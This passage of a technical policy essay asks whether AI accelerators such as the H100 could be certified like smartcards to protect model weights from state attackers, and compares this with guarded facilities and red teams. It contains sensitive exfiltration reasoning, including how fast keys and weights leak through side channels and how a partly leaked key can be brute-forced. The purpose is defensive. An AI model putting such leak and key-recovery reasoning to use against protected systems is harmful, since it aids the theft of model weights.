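According to Petrie, an H100 has 80 billion transistors. If we assume that a smartcard chip has 10 million, the H100 has 8,000 times as many. ENISA's figure for testing a new smartcard chip is three person-months. If testing effort grew in proportion to transistor count, an H100 would take 24,000 person-months, or 2,000 person-years.

Nobody would test every circuit in an accelerator separately, since many are copies of each other. Evaluators would concentrate on the parts that control access to the weights, which can be quite small. Each of Petrie's blocks, which checks signatures and generates random numbers, needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, less than a two-millionth of the H100's total. But someone would still have to show that the remaining logic cannot release the weights some other way, and smartcard evaluators have never had to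 do this for anything so large.

When firmware changes, the delay from retesting is a bigger problem than the cost. For a composite product on a certified smartcard chip, ENISA suggests one to three person-months of testing. At that rate, monthly firmware releases would keep one to three testers busy all year. An accelerator's firmware would probably take more, but its maker could afford a much larger team. The delay matters more when the maker fixes a serious flaw. Until evaluators finish testing the new version, the operator has to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and repaired firmware without a certificate. The repaired version is usually the better choice, so a sensible scheme would allow urgent fixes and test them afterwards.

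Short product generations leave little time for evaluation. elsiejang1 dates the first release of the H100's confidential mode to July 2023 and the announcement of Blackwell, the H100's successor, to March 2024. If an evaluation of the H100 had started in July 2023 and taken six months, the Joint Interpretation Library's best case for card software, it would have finished in January 2024, two months before the Blackwell announcement. An 18-month evaluation would have finished ten months after the announcement.

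A late certificate would still have some value. Companies keep using accelerators after the next generation appears, and smartcard certificates last a fairly long time (two French ones from 2025 that sec-certs compares are valid until 2030). Evaluators could also save time by starting on the design and early samples before the product goes on sale. For the current generation, though, a buyer might have to install thousands of accelerators before seeing a result.

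Smartcard makers can spread the cost of evaluation over many years because laboratories reuse earlier results for the same chip family. Accelerator makers could reuse fewer physical test results because they change the manufacturing process and layout so often, but they could still reuse reviews of shared code.

Buyers of accelerators also have less influence over their suppliers than banks do, because a bank that dislikes one chip can often buy another. The Foundation for American Innovation says the small number of AI hardware suppliers weakens buyers' position. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* tells companies to put security features in their purchase contracts, but that works only if the supplier agrees.

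Buyers still have some influence, however. According to elsiejang1, Nvidia began researching confidential computing for GPUs around 2019 because one customer asked for it. The feature took about four years to reach the market. A large AI developer that wants certified accelerators in 2030 should probably ask for them now.

### Why "high" does not mean proof against states

AVA_VAN.5 requires resistance to attackers of "high" attack potential, but the rating scale has no further grades above 31 points, and the categories in its table stop well below what a state can do. A product that meets the requirement may therefore not resist the strongest attackers.

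| Factor | Top of the smartcard table | SL5 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| People | Experts in at least two fields | About 1,000 people |
| Time | More than four months | Several years |
| Equipment | Several kinds of machine costing over €200,000 each | Whatever fits a budget of up to $1 billion |
| Samples | More than 100 | About 33,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, if the attacker bought nothing else |

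A team of eight experts in different fields, working for five months with two bespoke machines, gets the same points for time, expertise and equipment as 1,000 experts working for three years with the best laboratory in the world. The smaller team puts in 40 person-months and the larger one 36,000.

Smartcard evaluation rates some attacks as "not practical" even though an SL5 attacker could carry them out. At $30,000 per accelerator, reaching ENISA's limit of 2,000 samples for identification would cost $60 million, or 6% of the SL5 budget. An operation lasting several years could also reach the general time limit of three to five years. Both limits make sense for bank cards, because a single account isn't worth a $60 million attack to a criminal.

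The table also rates an attack's difficulty as if the attacker started with nothing. RAND warns that this overstates the difficulty for states, which build up tools and reuse them. A state that already has a chip laboratory needs almost no extra resources to use it on one more target, and a state with a spy in the design team already has the "critical" documents. Many national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. EUCLEAK showed that evaluators can miss an attack until somebody publishes it.

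An AVA_VAN.5 certificate therefore means that every attack the evaluators found requires at least a certain level of effort. Certification bodies could add higher grades, but scores at those grades would be less reliable, because a laboratory that spends three months on a chip has little basis for estimating what 1,000 people could do in three years.

Governments do not rely on civilian certificates alone to protect their own secrets. The US National Security Agency certifies "Type 1" encryption devices, which the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes as meeting a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3. The draft recommends Type 1 devices if the government is willing to cooperate, and leaves open whether devices certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 would be enough.

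### How fast a key and a model leak

A smartcard evaluator normally treats the loss of a key as a failure however slowly the key leaks, but the speed of a leak matters for model weights because they are so much larger. The table shows how long a thief needs to collect a 256-bit key, a terabyte of weights, and the same weights compressed tenfold. It assumes that every leaked bit is correct and useful.

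| Leak rate | 256-bit key | 100 GB (compressed model) | 1 TB (full model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | About 4 minutes | About 25,000 years | About 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | A quarter of a second | 25 years | 250 years |
| 1 million bits per second | Under a thousandth of a second | 9 days | 93 days |
| 1 billion bits per second | Under a millionth of a second | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |

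Even a leak of one bit an hour would reveal the whole 256-bit key in eleven days. The thief could stop after about 200 bits and have a computer try the remaining 2⁵⁶ possibilities, as people once did to break DES.

The key is useful only to someone who has the encrypted weights, but these are often easier to get than the key, for instance from ordinary cloud storage. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also specifies encrypted drives for large transfers between sites. A thief who copies such a drive needs only the 32-byte key to read the model. If the key leaks years later, the thief can decrypt every stolen copy that was encrypted with it. Changing the key in the meantime protects only copies encrypted afterwards.

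Splitting the model among ten accelerators, each with its own key, adds little protection against a leak of one bit per second, because all ten keys total 2,560 bits and would leak in 43 minutes. The main benefit is that the thief has to extract secrets from ten chips instead of one, which may matter a lot if each attempt is likely to destroy the chip.

Limits on outgoing data are more effective against theft of encrypted weights than of unencrypted ones, because well-encrypted data cannot be compressed. A thief sending the encrypted file over a restricted network connection has to send the full terabyte. A company should therefore restrict the movement of encrypted weights as strictly as that of unencrypted ones.

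Accelerator evaluators could base a test on this difference. Suppose a model stays valuable for two years and its owner can tolerate losing one gigabyte, or 1% of the compressed version. The total leak rate must then stay below about 127 bits per second. If a thief can collect different parts of the model from 100 accelerators at once, the limit for each falls to about 1.3 bits per second. Even at that rate, a key would leak in just over three minutes, so evaluators would have to test for key leaks separately and accept none.

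This test would be useful for emissions and restricted network connections, but much less useful for a probe on the accelerator's memory. A probe that captured one ten-thousandth of an H100's memory traffic would collect 330 megabytes per second, enough to fill 80 gigabytes in about four minutes. The evaluator therefore has to find the fastest channel, because measuring slow ones precisely is pointless if a fast one is open.

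The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has not yet set numbers for its limit on outgoing data and lists them among its open questions.

### Certification, or guards and red teams

Supporters of certification can point to the memory-bus attacks of 2025. An evaluation that included physical attackers should have found the weakness in the memory encryption from the design documents, before anyone built an interposer. A common standard would also let buyers compare accelerators and force manufacturers to state which attacks they exclude.

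Evaluating an accelerator would probably have a modest cost. If the evaluation took 20 person-years at $300,000 each, it would cost $6 million, or about 3% of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. The manufacturer could spread that cost over every accelerator of that generation.

Certification matters most where the AI developer doesn't control the building that houses the hardware. elsiejang1 describes an American policy of exporting complete AI systems, including chips and models, to allied countries, where local staff or officials may be able to reach the hardware. The developer cannot vet all those people, and even a guard could be working for an attacker, so the hardware itself has to resist tampering.

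A manufacturer may obtain a certificate by assuming away the difficult attacks. Buyers can address this by agreeing on a protection profile that forbids such assumptions, and smartcard buyers already benefit from one. A harder problem is that evaluators mostly find known attacks. Certification would remove cheap attacks like TEE.fail, but a state could still use those it has kept secret.

The case for spending the money on facilities and red teams starts with the many ways to steal weights without attacking hardware. RAND sorts its 38 ways to steal weights into nine categories and warns that strong protection in one category does not protect the others. Perhaps four of the 38 mainly involve attacking or tapping hardware: side channels, wiretaps, direct physical access, and breaking physical hardware security. Confidential computing also makes some software attacks harder but has little effect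 on extortion, infiltration by a new employee, or a forgotten copy of the weights.

Hardware also cannot protect secrets it does not hold. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can give away a valuable research idea in a brief conversation or by letting another person see a screen. A guarded building with carefully vetted staff protects both ideas and weights.

Improving a building or changing its procedures takes much less time than developing a new chip. A red team can then attack the whole system, including gaps between layers that evaluations of individual products miss. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, well ahead of the secure weight module. Some of the survey's authors have a commercial interest in red-teaming, but the ranking is plausible because writing a specification costs far less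 than designing a chip.

A red team that spends several weeks trying to get into a data centre is unlikely to discover a timing leak that took Roche two years to exploit. Red-team results have no common score, so a buyer cannot easily compare two companies that both passed. The team may also stop when it finds one easy way in, and leave the hardware untested.

Facility standards are not ready either. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training and that, outside classified sites, data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against electromagnetic emissions. Operators have to invent their own controls or treat an AI data centre like any other. Guards also cannot protect a processor that the attacker bought elsewhere.

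The choice between the two should depend mainly on who runs the data centre. A developer with its own guarded data centre has more to gain at first from red teams, vetting and a strict limit on outgoing data. It should still demand an AVA_VAN.5 root of trust, because the profile and the laboratories already exist and a stolen key would do so much damage. A developer that sends its weights to a customer or a foreign cloud company cannot rely on guards in the same way. It would be wise to keep its most valuable models in facilities it controls until an independent laboratory has attacked the accelerator as well as its root of trust.
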